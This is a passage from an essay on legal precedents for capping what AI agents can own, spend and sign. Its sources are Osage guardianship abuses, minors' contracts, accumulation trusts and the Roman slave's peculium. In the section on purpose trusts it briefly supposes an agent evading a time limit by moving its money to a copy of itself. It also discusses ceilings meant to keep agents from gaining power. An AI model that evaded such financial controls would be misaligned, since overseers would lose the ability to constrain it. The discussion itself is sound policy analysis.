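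A lender to a company run by an AI agent could use the same limits on purpose and debt, and would have the same reasons to enforce them. For risks to the public, the law would have to make an insurer or a regulator responsible for enforcement. Rules that require a person to approve an AI agent's large commitments could also fail in the way the Chicago manager's veto did. A person responsible for 500 agents cannot review much of what they do, and requiring approval has little effect unless a bank or registry blocks the transaction until the person approves it.

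## Guardianship and the Osage oil money

The law also requires somebody else's approval when lawmakers or courts doubt that a person can manage money. Children cannot bind themselves to most contracts, and courts appoint guardians to manage the property of some adults. In the 1920s the United States imposed guardians and a payment limit on members of the Osage tribe in Oklahoma, who had become rich from oil. Many guardians used their position to take the money.

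### Eleven waistcoats

A minor's contracts are usually voidable, and only the minor can cancel them. The main exception is for necessaries, which are goods and services that minors need and that suit their way of life. The minor must pay a reasonable price for these, which may be less than the agreed price. Without this exception, a shop would have little reason to give a young person credit for food or a winter coat.

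In *Nash v Inman* (1908), a Savile Row tailor named Nash sued Inman, a Cambridge undergraduate, for the price of clothes that included eleven fancy waistcoats. Inman was under 21, then the age of majority. English statute then made minors' purchases void rather than voidable, except for necessaries. Inman's father testified that his son already had plenty of clothes. The Court of Appeal held that Nash had to prove both that the waistcoats suited a student of Inman's background and that Inman needed them when they arrived. Nash lost because he could not prove the need.

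The result depended on what clothes Inman already owned, which his tailor could not easily check. Sellers usually avoid this problem by asking young customers for cash or a parent's guarantee.

### How a court supervises a guardian

The law presumes that adults can manage their own affairs, so a court appoints a guardian only after someone persuades it otherwise. Many American states call a guardian who manages only money a conservator. Families can sometimes avoid guardianship by leaving money in a spendthrift trust, where the trustees control it until they pay it to the beneficiary.

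Suppose a woman with dementia has a $300,000 house and $200,000 in savings, and a court appoints her nephew to manage her property. He must file an inventory of what she owns and then a yearly account of what he has received and spent. He may also need a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to cover her losses, up to a stated amount, if he steals from her. The court can reduce the bond by ordering the bank not to release her savings to him without a court order. He will probably also need the court's approval to sell the house.

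The blocked account is the strongest of these safeguards because the bank prevents the theft. An annual accounting helps only if someone compares it with the bank statements, and the money may be gone by then. The bond pays out only if someone notices the loss.

### A thousand dollars a quarter

In 1906 Congress divided most of the Osage reservation among the tribe's members but reserved the oil and gas to the tribe as a whole. According to the FBI's *Osage Indian Murder Cases* (1953), there were 2,229 members, each with an equal share of the income. The Osage called this share a headright, which passed to the owner's heirs. Famous Trials, a website on legal history, reports that the annual payment per person rose from $221 in 1915 to $12,400 in 1923.

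The 1906 act also took away every member's capacity to sell allotted land for 25 years. An adult could escape this restriction with a certificate of competency from the Secretary of the Interior. Guardianship was separate, and Congress placed it under Oklahoma's county courts in 1912. An adult without a certificate was "restricted" but did not necessarily have a guardian.

In March 1921 the U.S. Congress limited how much oil money restricted members could receive. Adults with certificates still got their full share. Adults without them got up to $1,000 a quarter, and the parents or guardians of minors got $500. The government had to invest the rest in bonds or deposit it in Oklahoma banks for the member's benefit. One headright paid $12,400 in 1923, of which a restricted adult would have received $4,000.

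The classification was racial. The 1921 act removed the restrictions on selling land from every adult with less than one-half Indian blood, however badly that person managed money, while those with half or more still needed a certificate. A Quapaw act approved the same day let the Secretary lift restrictions from an owner who was "as competent as the average white man" in business. The US Supreme Court later described the limit on payments as a response to "gross extravagance and waste". Some Osage people probably wasted money, but white people who grew rich from the same oil did not have to prove to a federal official that they could be trusted with it.

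The limit also did not apply to borrowing, so merchants kept selling to restricted Osage on credit. Under the act, the income of an incompetent adult with a guardian was to go to the guardian, but it was unclear whether the $1,000 limit applied.

The Interior Department at first decided that the limit of $1,000 a quarter did not apply to guardians, who could have the full income if they agreed to invest it in approved bonds or bank deposits. The guardian of Rosa Lasley, whom a county court had declared incompetent in 1919, rejected that condition and sued for her money, which came to about $9,000 by early 1922. In *Work v. Lynn*, decided in November 1924, the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to only $1,000 a quarter, but that the department could not tell him how to invest it. By then guardians had received large sums above the limit, while restricted adults who handled their own money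 had not.

Six weeks later, in *Wright v. Lamb* (1924), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma held that the 1921 act did not restrict how much a guardian could spend from the estate. The ward was a woman over 80 with property worth more than $100,000. The federal limit applied to the money her guardian received each quarter, while the county court controlled spending from the estate.

### The guardians

Osage guardians had to file accounts, post bonds and get court approval, all safeguards that courts still use today. The 1912 act added a federal check. As the Oklahoma court explained in *In re Pitts' Guardianship* (1925), copies of the papers in a guardianship case had to go to the superintendent of the Osage Agency, the federal office responsible for the tribe. But a superintendent who found something wrong could only ask the county court to act.

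Bloomberg's 2022 podcast episode *The Guardianship* reconstructs one case from a lawyer's files. Myron Bangs Jr. was 13 when his mother died in 1921, leaving him land and valuable headrights. His official guardian was Cecil Drummond, but Cecil's brother Fred Gentner Drummond, who ran the local store, made the decisions. A third brother, Jack, provided the surety bond. A bank or insurer with its own money at risk would have had some reason to watch the Drummonds, but Jack was guaranteeing his own family's conduct.

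Bangs was educated, flew his own plane and wrote detailed letters of complaint to federal officials, but the government still classed him as incompetent, and his guardianship lasted until he was 28. When the Osage Agency did not help him, he hired a lawyer and commissioned a private audit. The auditors reported that Fred Gentner had sold some of Bangs's land for $1,000 and bought it back a few months later with $7,000 of Bangs's money. They also said that guardians submitted receipts in no standard form, which made an accurate government review "almost impossible". Fred Gentner resigned in 1935, having collected more than $15,000 in fees.

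In 1941 the federal government sued the three brothers over another transaction, in which Fred Gentner had charged Bangs $3,732.99 for land that, according to the government, Bangs had already inherited. The judge found no evidence of fraud. He accepted that the brothers had been keeping the land from the mother's new husband and that the payment covered a debt she owed. He also noted that the county court had approved the arrangement and the superintendent had known about it. Whatever the merits of this case, court approval gives a guardian a defence even if the court paid little attention to what it approved.

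Some wards had much less protection than Bangs. Gertrude Bonnin, a Native American writer and campaigner, attended a hearing in November 1923 about Martha Axe Roberts, a Shawnee woman who had inherited one and a half headrights from her Osage husband. Roberts's income was at least $15,000 a year, and she was supposed to receive $75 a week. Bonnin reported that Roberts's guardian instead gave her $1.50 or $2.50 at a time and called it a loan. He took her car and furniture, and put a notice in a newspaper warning the public not to give her credit. A doctor treating her baby heard about the notice and left, and the baby died. Sellers need a warning like this to respect a spending limit, but here it gave the guardian control over whether anyone would help Roberts.

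Nobody knows how much the guardians stole. The usual figure is $8 million, but writers disagree about what it measures. Vincent Schilling writes on History.com that the Indian Rights Association, a campaigning group, estimated in 1924 that guardians had stolen at least that much. In Marketplace's *How settlers abused financial guardianship in the Osage Nation* (2023), the figure comes from a 1985 history by Terry Wilson and refers to money that guardians "were paid" from their wards' accounts, which could include lawful fees. The Interior Department sued 25 guardians in 1924, and all of them settled before trial.

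### The killings

An outsider could also get Osage oil money by inheriting a headright. The FBI's *Murder and Mayhem in the Osage Hills* (2005) counts at least two dozen unexplained deaths in the area in the early 1920s, though not all of the dead were Osage. EBSCO's *Osage Indian murders* puts the number of Osage killed at more than 60. The true number is uncertain, partly because officials falsified death certificates, according to the Osage Nation's fact sheet *Reign of Terror*.

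William Hale, a cattleman whose nephew Ernest Burkhart had married an Osage woman named Mollie, arranged the best-documented murders. He had Mollie's relatives killed so that their headrights would pass to her household. A gunman shot her sister Anna Brown in May 1921, and in March 1923 a bomb killed another sister, Rita Smith, along with Rita's husband and their servant. Hale also held a $25,000 insurance policy on the life of Mollie's cousin Henry Roan, whom another gunman shot in early 1923. A jury convicted Hale in 1929.

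A page from the National Archives' *Records Pertaining to the Osage Indian Murders, Register of Guardians* lists Ernest Burkhart as guardian of his and Mollie's children. Courts often appoint a parent, and here this gave control of the children's money to a man who was helping to kill their relatives. The 1921 limit may have increased the reward for such murders, because income the government withheld stayed in the owner's account and passed to the heirs, though the headright itself was probably worth more.

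### The 1925 reform

In 1924 Bonnin, Charles Fabens and Matthew Sniffen published the pamphlet *Oklahoma's Poor Rich Indians*. They argued that a whole community could profit from guardianship. Banks wanted the guardian's deposits, merchants wanted the ward's custom, and the county judge wanted to be re-elected. Oklahoma had by then limited each guardian to five wards, but they pointed out that five rich wards could pay for a guardian's fine house and expensive car. According to a catalogue note to the House Committee on Indian Affairs' *Investigation of the administration of Indian affairs in the state of Oklahoma* (1924), the resolution for an inquiry was "wholly on account of" this pamphlet. The hearings ran from 11 November to 12 December.

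Federal lawyers were already supervising guardians elsewhere in the state. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs reported in 1924 that eight of them, covering 40 counties where other tribes lived, had removed 184 delinquent guardians in a year. But a 1915 official report had estimated that those counties had about 60,000 guardianship cases, far more than eight lawyers could examine.

Congress changed the Osage rules in February 1925. *An Act To amend the Act of Congress of March 3, 1921* (1925) gave guardians 30 days to file a sworn, itemised account and return whatever they still held from payments above $4,000 a year for an adult or $2,000 for a minor. From then on, a guardian needed written approval from both the county court and the superintendent to spend the payments, and nobody could become guardian of a restricted Osage without the Secretary's consent. The act also made a restricted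 member's future debt contracts invalid unless the Secretary approved them, and barred anyone convicted of killing an Osage from inheriting the victim's estate.

One provision of the act let restricted adults ask to receive all their future income without supervision, and the Secretary could refuse only after a hearing and a finding that they were wasting it. The government now had to produce evidence about the individual, but the act still used blood fractions elsewhere. Only heirs "of Indian blood" could inherit restricted property from an Osage who was at least half Indian, with an exception for people already married.

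The new rules moved much of the control from guardians to federal officials, who could also abuse it. The 1925 act let the agency release withheld money for a member's benefit, including medical care. From 1926 to 1930 about a thousand restricted Osage paid more than $2.3 million in medical bills, and the agency did not review the charges. Some Osage asked doctors and merchants to bill the agency for things they had never supplied and pass part of the payment back in cash, because they had no other way to reach their own savings. In 1938 the acting Secretary of the Interior wrote that audits had found many guardians still profiting from their wards. That year the U.S. Congress (1938) kept the $1,000 quarterly figure, and federal regulations still contain it, although prices have risen more than fifteenfold since 1921.

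### What courts know about guardians today

Modern American guardianship has no racial test, but courts still have trouble supervising guardians. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and exploitation by guardians in 45 states and the District of Columbia between 1990 and 2010. In 20 closed cases that it examined in detail, guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. Courts had failed to screen the guardian adequately in six of these cases and to supervise the guardian after appointment in 12.

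The GAO also tested how four states certify professional guardians. Its investigators invented two applicants, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number, and both met the requirements in all four states. None of the states checked credit history or verified the Social Security number.

These findings cannot show how common abuse is, because the GAO chose cases in which something had gone wrong, and allegations are not proof. In 2016 it concluded that the national extent of abuse was unknown. Court officials in six states could not give it reliable figures, and some courts did not have complete records of the ages of people under guardianship. A widely quoted estimate that American guardians look after about 1.3 million adults and $50 billion of their property is extrapolated from incomplete state data. Courts need audited accounts to tell honest guardians from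 undetected abusers, and Minnesota has gone further than most states by making conservators file their accounts online and having professional auditors review them.

### Support instead of a guardian

Many disability campaigners think better supervision would not fix guardianship, because even an honest guardian takes decisions away from the person. Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. States must give them the support they need to use it and ensure their equal right to own property and control their financial affairs.

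Under supported decision-making, the woman in the earlier example might choose her nephew to explain a bank's offer, talk through the alternatives and help her tell the bank what she wants. She would make the decision and sign the contract, and he could not sign without her. A dishonest supporter could still influence her, though, and there may be no accounts for a court to inspect.

Countries disagree about whether Article 12 allows guardianship. The UN committee that monitors the convention said in 2014 that countries must replace guardianship with supported decision-making. When a person's wishes are impossible to discover, the committee said, others should follow the best interpretation of that person's "will and preferences" instead of judging what is best. Canada had already reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances, and Australia had declared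 that it understood the convention to allow it as a last resort. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, although Texas passed a law recognising supported decision-making agreements in 2015 and other states followed. Colombia went further and abolished guardianship for disabled adults in 2019.

The committee's position is hardest to apply to someone in a coma or with very advanced dementia. Somebody else has to decide whether to sell that person's house, whatever the law calls the arrangement. Such cases justify keeping a narrow power to decide for others, but not taking away a person's control of all her money when she needs help with one large decision.

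### Whose benefit?

Guardianship is supposed to benefit the person it restricts. The nephew has to serve his aunt's interests, and the law of minors' contracts protected Inman at his tailor's expense. But a cap on what an AI agent can own, spend and sign would mainly protect other people, including those it trades with and a public worried about concentrated economic power.

This difference affects when a limit should change. A person who learns to manage money, or recovers from an illness, has a good claim to be free of a guardian. Greater skill in an AI agent may likewise be a reason to relax a ceiling meant to prevent foolish purchases. But if the ceiling is meant to keep the agent from gaining power, greater skill could justify lowering it, since a more capable agent could do more with the same money. A certificate of competency would address only the risk of foolish purchases.

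The justification for a ceiling would also have to change if AI systems had interests of their own. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates, from non-fictional persons, such as human beings, whose rights rest on facts about their nature. A legislature can cap or dissolve a company without wronging the company, though it may wrong the shareholders or employees. If an AI system could suffer, or had a life that could go well or badly for it, the legislature could no longer justify the ceiling just by pointing out that the law had created the owner.

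Even if an AI system had interests of its own, a ceiling on what it can own or spend would not necessarily be unjust. Governments already restrict people's money to protect others, for instance by capping political donations or freezing a suspect's assets. But they normally need evidence of a danger and must keep the limit in proportion to it, and the person affected can challenge the decision. An AI system with interests could have a claim to similar safeguards. Whether any AI system has such interests is disputed, and an operator with a profitable agent would have an obvious motive to say that its agent does. The Osage case is a reason to be suspicious of those who defend limits too, because Congress presented the limit as protection for the owners while their neighbours got rich from administering it.

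The blocked account is a good model for AI agents, as long as whoever controls the block has no share in the money and no ties to the operator like those between Jack Drummond and his brothers.

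## Trust restrictions, from the Thellusson will to perpetual trusts

A guardian manages money that still belongs to the ward, but trustees legally own the property they manage. The person who sets up a trust, called the settlor, transfers property to the trustees, who must use it for the beneficiaries as the settlor directed. The settlor can tell the trustees to reinvest all the income for decades before anyone receives it, and the trustees may not spend it on themselves. A fortune can therefore keep growing while nobody is free to spend it. English and American law used to limit how long a fortune could grow this way, though not how large it could become. Legislatures have since relaxed or removed many of those limits.

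### Peter Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a merchant and banker from Geneva, moved to London in 1760 and lent heavily to slave plantations in the Caribbean. When he died in 1797, his family put his wealth at nearly £1 million, although *Slavery Connections of Brodsworth Hall (1600-c.1830)* (Seymour and Haggerty, 2010) gives £700,000 as a more realistic figure. He left £23,000 to each of his three sons, smaller sums to his daughters and an income to his wife. The rest, which contemporaries put at about £600,000, went to trustees, who had to reinvest the income in land until all nine sons and grandsons alive at his death had died. The trustees would then divide the fund among the eldest male descendants of the three sons, so none of the nine could ever share in it.

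The family challenged the will. One question was whether it broke the rule against perpetuities, which judges had developed in the late seventeenth century to stop owners from controlling property for too long after their deaths. Under that rule, a gift was valid only if it was certain to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when it was made. A gift to the first of a man's children to become a doctor would break the rule if none of them was a doctor yet, because the first might qualify more than 21 years after his death.

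Thellusson's will complied because the heirs would be known as soon as the last of the nine died. In 1805 Lord Eldon held in the House of Lords that the will complied even though the nine would get nothing from the fund. He added that an owner could make trustees accumulate income for as long as the law let him postpone the gift.

### What £600,000 should have become

The forecasts alarmed people. One well-known estimate was that the £600,000 would grow to between £19 million and £38.4 million (Sitkoff 2005, *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*). Compounding at 5% a year, the fund would reach £19 million after 71 years and £38.4 million after 85. The trust could have lasted that long if one of the grandsons had lived to a great age, but the last of the nine died in February 1856, after about 59 years.

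The table shows what £600,000 becomes if trustees reinvest all the income.

| Years of growth | At 1% | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | £0.7 million | £1.1 million | £1.7 million |
| 59 (Thellusson's trust) | £1.1 million | £3.4 million | £10.7 million |
| 125 (the English limit today) | £2.1 million | £24 million | £267 million |

The actual fund came to less than £1 million, so it grew by less than 0.9% a year. The heirs then had to go to court over whether "eldest" meant the senior branch of the family or the oldest man. In 1859 the House of Lords chose the senior branches and divided the estate between two descendants.

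The Times' *Winged Riches*, reprinted in a New Zealand newspaper in 1859, blamed the lawyers. It called the lawsuit Thellusson's true heir, still spending his money after sixty years. The costs were large. In an 1833 parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard, Sir Robert Peel cited £178,827 in legal and management expenses since Thellusson's death. One MP claimed that the lawyers took £9,000 of the estate's £25,000 annual income, and another replied that they took only £3,000.

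But legal costs can explain only part of the shortfall. Peel's figure averages about £5,000 a year. If the trustees had invested that money at 5% until 1856, the fund would have been about £1.5 million larger. The fund ended nearly £10 million below what steady growth at 5% would have produced. It also earned very little. After 36 years of reinvestment at 5%, its income in 1833 would have been about £174,000, seven times the figure MPs mentioned. Sitkoff notes that the law long pushed trustees towards fixed-return investments, such as mortgages and bonds, and that trusts pay fees that an ordinary owner avoids. Thellusson's trustees also had to buy land.

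Other accumulation plans have also disappointed. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Each fund was to grow for a century, pay out most of its money, and then grow for another century. By 1990 Boston's fund had less than $5 million and Philadelphia's had less than half that. Sitkoff quotes the trusts scholar David Hayton's conclusion that the "economic and social fears of accumulation have proved groundless". He argues that a trust could gather a disproportionate share of wealth only by outperforming all other investments.

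Thellusson's trust stayed small because it earned so little, so it is weak evidence that a well-run fund would be harmless. A fund that never spends anything can overtake other owners even if it earns only average returns, because they spend some of theirs. Suppose a fund and another owner each start with £1 million and earn 5% a year. The fund spends nothing, while the other owner spends three-fifths of the income and so grows their fortune by only 2% a year. After 59 years, the fund has £17.8 million and the other owner has £3.2 million.

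### Ceilings in time

Parliament acted before anyone knew how the experiment would end. According to the explanatory notes in the Ministry of Justice's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* (2009), people feared that endless accumulation could concentrate enough private wealth to compromise the nation's economic independence or even threaten the power of the Crown. The Accumulations Act 1800 limited accumulation to one of four periods:

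- the settlor's own life;
- 21 years from the settlor's death;
- the childhood of anyone alive or already conceived when the settlor died;
- the childhood of anyone who, as an adult, would have been entitled to the income.

The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own will. In later trusts, once the permitted period ended, the income went to whoever would have received it if the settlor had not ordered the accumulation. That person had a strong reason to enforce the limit. Jennie McGraw Fiske's relatives had a similar reason when they kept her money from Cornell.

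The 1800 Act and the rule against perpetuities both limited how long wealth could grow without an owner free to spend it, but a settlor could begin with any amount. At 5% a year, a 21-year limit would have held Thellusson's fund to about £1.7 million, while a settlor ten times as rich could have ended up with ten times as much.

Drafters also lengthened the perpetuity period by measuring it with the lives of people who were not relatives. An English "royal lives clause" used every descendant of Queen Victoria alive at the settlor's death. American scholars imagined a settlor choosing a dozen healthy babies from long-lived families, which would make the trust last about a century. The limit on accumulation did not apply to trusts set up by companies.

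Trustees could have avoided either limit by moving the money into a new trust just before the period ended. English law now prevents this in the usual case. If trustees use a limited power under one trust to create another, the perpetuity period still runs from the start of the first. In 1933, Delaware instead let a new period begin, although Congress later discouraged the practice by taxing it.

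### Repeal in England and America

The Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, recommended in 1998 that Parliament abolish most limits on accumulation. Section 13 of the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* did so for new trusts from April 2010. Section 5 replaced the old perpetuity periods with a single period of 125 years, whatever the settlor writes. In practice this also limits how long most private trusts can accumulate income, but as the table shows, 125 years is a very loose limit for a fund that earns 5%. Charities can last indefinitely, but Parliament kept a stricter limit on how long they can accumulate income, generally 21 years or the settlor's lifetime.

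In the United States, a federal tax gave states a reason to abolish the rule against perpetuities. Wealthy families had avoided estate tax by leaving property in trust for their children and then their grandchildren. The children had rights to the property only for life, so no estate tax was due on it when they died. In 1986 Congress taxed such arrangements but exempted the first $1 million that each donor put in trust. Congress relied on state perpetuities law to end the exempt trusts, so in a state without the rule the exemption could last forever.

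The tax saving compounds as well. *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach 2005) cites another author's calculation for $1 million that grows by 5% a year after income tax. An exempt trust would have $131.5 million after a century. If the government took 47% every 25 years, the family would have $10.4 million. The example shows why estate planners became interested, though Sitkoff and Schanzenbach doubt its assumptions.

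In 1995, Delaware abolished the rule against perpetuities for most property held in trust. According to the bill's official summary, Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota, which had already abolished the rule, had "a competitive advantage over Delaware". Other states followed, competing for trusts much as they had once competed for corporate charters. By the end of 2004, twenty states allowed perpetual trusts or something close to them. Utah and Wyoming set limits of 1,000 years.

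Sitkoff and Schanzenbach measured how much business these changes attracted, using the annual reports that banks and other trustees filed with federal regulators from 1985 to 2003. They compared the change in trust assets in states that abolished the rule with the change over the same years in states that kept it. This removes the effect of a rising stock market, which raises trust assets everywhere. They also adjusted for population, income and other changes in trust law. On average, abolition raised a state's trust assets by about $6 billion, at a time when the average state had $19 billion. Seventeen states had abolished the rule by 2003, which implies a total increase of roughly $100 billion, or a tenth of all the trust assets in the reports.

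The 95% confidence interval for that total runs from $11 billion to $200 billion. The data do not distinguish old trusts that moved from new ones that people would otherwise have set up at home, though Sitkoff and Schanzenbach think most were new. Many trustees do not report to federal bank regulators, so the true figure may well be higher.

Only states that did not tax the income of trusts from elsewhere gained any noticeable business. They competed hard for this money even though it brought them no direct tax revenue, apparently because local banks and lawyers wanted the fees. Trustees may have earned as much as $1 billion a year from the $100 billion.

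Perpetual trusts have since spread further. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach reported in *Perpetuities, Taxes, and Asset Protection* (2008) that nearly half the states had abolished the rule against perpetuities, outright or in effect, since 1986. In a later post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, one of the two and a co-author wrote that the $100 billion figure understates the current effect because the data were by then ten years old. They also noted that nine state constitutions still forbid "perpetuities", including those of five states that claim to allow perpetual trusts. Kraning's *Trust the Process* describes South Dakota as the centre of the industry, with clients who include billionaires and wealthy foreigners.

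Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Kades (2023) argues in *One Trust, Two Taxes* that perpetual trusts let rich families entrench their status generation after generation, and calls this a threat to democracy. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach answer a narrower worry, that the dead will control property forever. Standard trust forms let each generation end the trust by giving the property to the next outright, which nobody could do under Thellusson's will. But the law does not require a clause granting this power, and lawyers told Sitkoff and Schanzenbach about clients who leave it out because they want permanent control. Even with the clause, a family can keep its trust going and build up wealth in the way that worries Kades.

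Where the rule survives, it can stop an extravagant plan. In 2004 a Texas court struck down a will that would have let money accumulate for 346 years to provide a million-dollar trust fund for every American adult.

### Spendthrift trusts

A spendthrift trust restricts the beneficiary instead of the fund. Suppose a father leaves $1 million to trustees, who must pay his son $40,000 a year. A spendthrift clause prevents the son from selling or pledging future payments and his creditors from seizing them. If the son owes a car dealer $60,000, the dealer cannot collect from the trustees, though it can pursue the money once the son receives it. The clause works like a limit on the son's capacity, because he cannot commit next year's income.

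Some creditors can collect despite the clause. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, lets a child, spouse or former spouse collect support that a court has ordered the son to pay. It makes similar exceptions for a lawyer or anyone else who has won a judgment for work done to protect the son's interest in the trust, and for government claims where a statute allows them. It makes no exception for a pedestrian the son injures with his new car.

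American law traditionally stopped people from using these trusts to shield their own assets from creditors. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach give the example of a surgeon who puts assets in a trust for the surgeon's own benefit and injures a patient five years later. Under the traditional rule, the patient can take everything the trustees could have paid the surgeon. Alaska reversed this rule in 1997, and Delaware followed the same year. By 2005 at least seven states had such laws, and the patient might recover nothing from a trust in one of them. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach found no consistent evidence that these laws brought in much business. Hofri-Winogradow considers trust reforms likely to reduce social welfare when they result from jurisdictions competing for clients and funds.

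None of this limits how large the fund can be. A spendthrift trust has the opposite effect of a minimum asset requirement for anyone the beneficiary injures, because it puts money that could have paid for the harm out of their reach.

### How much does a horse need?

A trust normally needs a beneficiary who can sue the trustees, but the law makes a few exceptions. English law allows private trusts for purposes such as maintaining a grave, if they last only a limited time. The Uniform Trust Code allows trusts for animals in section 408 and for other private purposes in section 409. An animal trust ends when the last animal dies, and most other purpose trusts can last up to 21 years. A person named in the trust or appointed by a court can enforce either kind.

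Both sections also include a rare kind of limit on how much property a trust can hold. If a court finds that the trust has more than its purpose requires, it can remove the excess. Unless the trust's terms provide otherwise, the excess goes back to the settlor or, if the settlor has died, to whoever inherits from the estate.

Suppose a woman leaves $500,000 for the care of her two horses, which together cost $12,000 a year to keep. A vet expects them to live another 15 years. If the fund earns 3% a year above inflation, the trustees need about $143,000 today to pay for 15 years of care, or about $179,000 for 20 years. A cautious judge might leave $200,000 in the trust, to allow for a long life and some expensive operations, and send the other $300,000 to the woman's heirs.

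In 2008 a New York judge used a similar state law to cut the hotel owner Leona Helmsley's trust for her dog from $12 million to $2 million.

A ceiling based on need can rise with prices, unlike the $1,000 a quarter that Congress fixed for the Osage in 1921. The heirs have a reason to ask for a review, since they receive the excess. But the settlor can raise the ceiling by describing a more expensive purpose, such as keeping the horses in a heated stable with a full-time groom. The judge also has to predict the costs, and if the horses live longer than expected, the heirs may already have spent the excess.

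The same kind of ceiling could suit an AI agent with a narrow job, such as keeping a public archive online, because a court could estimate the cost of the servers and release any money beyond that. It would not restrain an agent whose purpose is to make money, since that agent can always use more. A time limit would work better for such an agent, if the agent could not restart the period by transferring its money to a copy of itself.

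## The Roman slave's fund and its proposed digital version

Roman slaves could not own anything, but many masters let a slave run a business with a fund called the peculium. If the business failed, the master could owe no more than the fund's value. Since 2008, several lawyers and AI researchers have proposed similar funds for AI agents. The Roman fund had no maximum size, and the modern versions mostly concern the minimum amount of money an agent must have, not the maximum it may have.

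### Property that the slave did not own

The rules for the slave's fund, or *peculium*, survive in book 15 of the Digest, a collection of jurists' writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. Scott (1932) translated the book into English in *The Enactments of Justinian. The Digest or Pandects. Book XV*. The jurist Ulpian explained that *peculium* meant a small sum, but the fund could include land, goods, money that customers owed and other slaves.

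The master owned everything in the slave's fund. It could include the slave's savings, gifts from outsiders and other things the slave acquired that the master would have allowed. The master could also add his own property by handing it over, but deciding to add it was not enough. He could take anything out just by changing his mind.

Under the older law, a master could benefit from a slave's contracts, but nobody could force the master to perform them. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, explain that this made outsiders reluctant to deal with slaves. As slave-run businesses multiplied, the praetors, the magistrates in charge of litigation, gradually created six legal actions that outsiders could bring against the master.

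These rules treated human beings as assets. The jurist Julian discussed a case in which a slave's fund included another slave, worth five gold coins, and that second slave died. Julian focused on whether the first slave still owed the master five coins.

### What a wool merchant could recover

Suppose a slave named Stichus sells cloth. He buys wool on credit for 120 gold coins, and business goes badly. When the wool merchant's case comes to judgment, the fund contains only wool and cloth, worth 100. Stichus also owes his master 40.

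In the ordinary action on the peculium, the master could first deduct what the slave owed him, so the merchant recovers 60. Ulpian justified the deduction by presuming that the master had already collected his debt, ahead of the other creditors. If the fund later grew, the merchant could sue again for the rest.

A master could not avoid this action by forbidding the business. The jurist Paul considered a shop notice that read, "I forbid any business to be transacted with my slave Januarius." The notice protected the master from owing the full debt as the shop's owner, but creditors could still claim against the fund.

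If the master knew that Stichus was trading with the fund's stock, the merchant had a better action, the *actio tributoria*. Heine and Quintavalla explain that the master then had to share the stock with the other creditors in proportion to their claims. In this example, the claims total 160, so the merchant gets three-quarters of the stock, worth 75, and the master gets 25.

The merchant could also claim whatever the master had gained from the deal. In one of Ulpian's examples, a slave who owes his master 30 coins borrows 40 and spends them on the master's household, and the master is liable for the difference of 10. If 50 coins' worth of the wool clothed the master's other slaves, the master's gain is 50 minus the 40 that Stichus owed him, or 10. By the same reasoning, Stichus has cleared his debt, so the master can deduct nothing from the fund. If the fund is still worth 100, the merchant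 recovers that 100 plus the gain of 10, or 110.

Finally, a master who had authorised the purchase owed the whole price. He could authorise it by telling the merchant to supply Stichus at the master's risk, or by appointing Stichus to run a shop and buy its wool.

| What the merchant can show | Recovers |
|---|---|
| Stichus had a fund | 60 |
| The master knew Stichus was trading with it | 75 |
| The master's household used 50 coins' worth of the wool | 110 |
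| The master authorised the purchase | 120 |

Ulpian wrote that if a master took anything out of the fund before judgment to cheat creditors, the court would count it as still there. But an honest withdrawal reduced what creditors could recover from the fund.

### A cap that rose with the fund

One jurist compared the peculium to a man, because it was born, grew, declined and died. Nothing in book 15 limited its growth, and the cap on the master's liability rose with it. If Stichus's fund had reached 10,000 coins after deductions, his master could have owed up to 10,000 on his contracts. The fund had no minimum size either, since a master could let a slave trade with almost nothing.

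Some slaves controlled great wealth. Pliny the Elder complained that Rotundus, a slave who managed public money in Spain for the emperor Claudius, had a silver dish weighing 500 Roman pounds, about 160 kilograms. Musicus Scurranus, a slave of the emperor Tiberius, held a treasury post in Gaul. When he died on a visit to Rome, 16 of his own slaves were with him, including a doctor, two cooks and a trader, and they put up a monument to him. Emperors' slaves were far richer than most slaves, but even they had no legal right to keep what they had.

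The real limit on a slave's fortune was the master's power to take it back. An operator who can empty an AI agent's account has a similar power but may not want to use it while the agent is making money. Nobody would have that power over the ownerless agent that Leibo and colleagues imagine.

Slaves who held other slaves are a precedent for AI agents that employ sub-agents. A sub-slave could have a separate fund, which counted as part of the fund above it. Suppose Stichus has a sub-slave, Pamphilus, who has a fund of 20 coins and buys dye for 20. According to two jurists whom Ulpian cites, the master could deduct what Stichus owed him from Pamphilus's fund as well as from Stichus's own. The dye seller might then find the smaller fund empty even though Pamphilus owed the master nothing. Ulpian thought, however, that a creditor who had sued on a sub-slave's fund could then sue on the fund above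 it. A careful dye seller would still have had to ask about Stichus's finances, and a seller dealing with a sub-agent would have the same problem.

### Funds for software

Andrew Katz, an English technology lawyer, made an early proposal in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), an article for the Society for Computers and Law. Owners who registered a software agent would be liable only up to the value of a ring-fenced fund, while owners who did not would probably be liable for everything the agent did. An insurer or other financial institution would back the fund, requiring the full amount as a deposit at first, then accepting a smaller deposit and an annual fee once it understood the risk. The cap would not apply to fraud, or to dangerous goods that killed or injured someone.

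The register would show who owned the agent, how large its fund was and what claims might still arise from its earlier deals. This would help the sawmill in the timber example, which could not see what else the AI agent had signed that morning. Suppose the agent has a $100,000 fund and two open contracts, on which it could owe up to $40,000 and $30,000. The register would show that $30,000 is uncommitted, so a sawmill that could lose $50,000 on a new deal could refuse it or ask for more cover.

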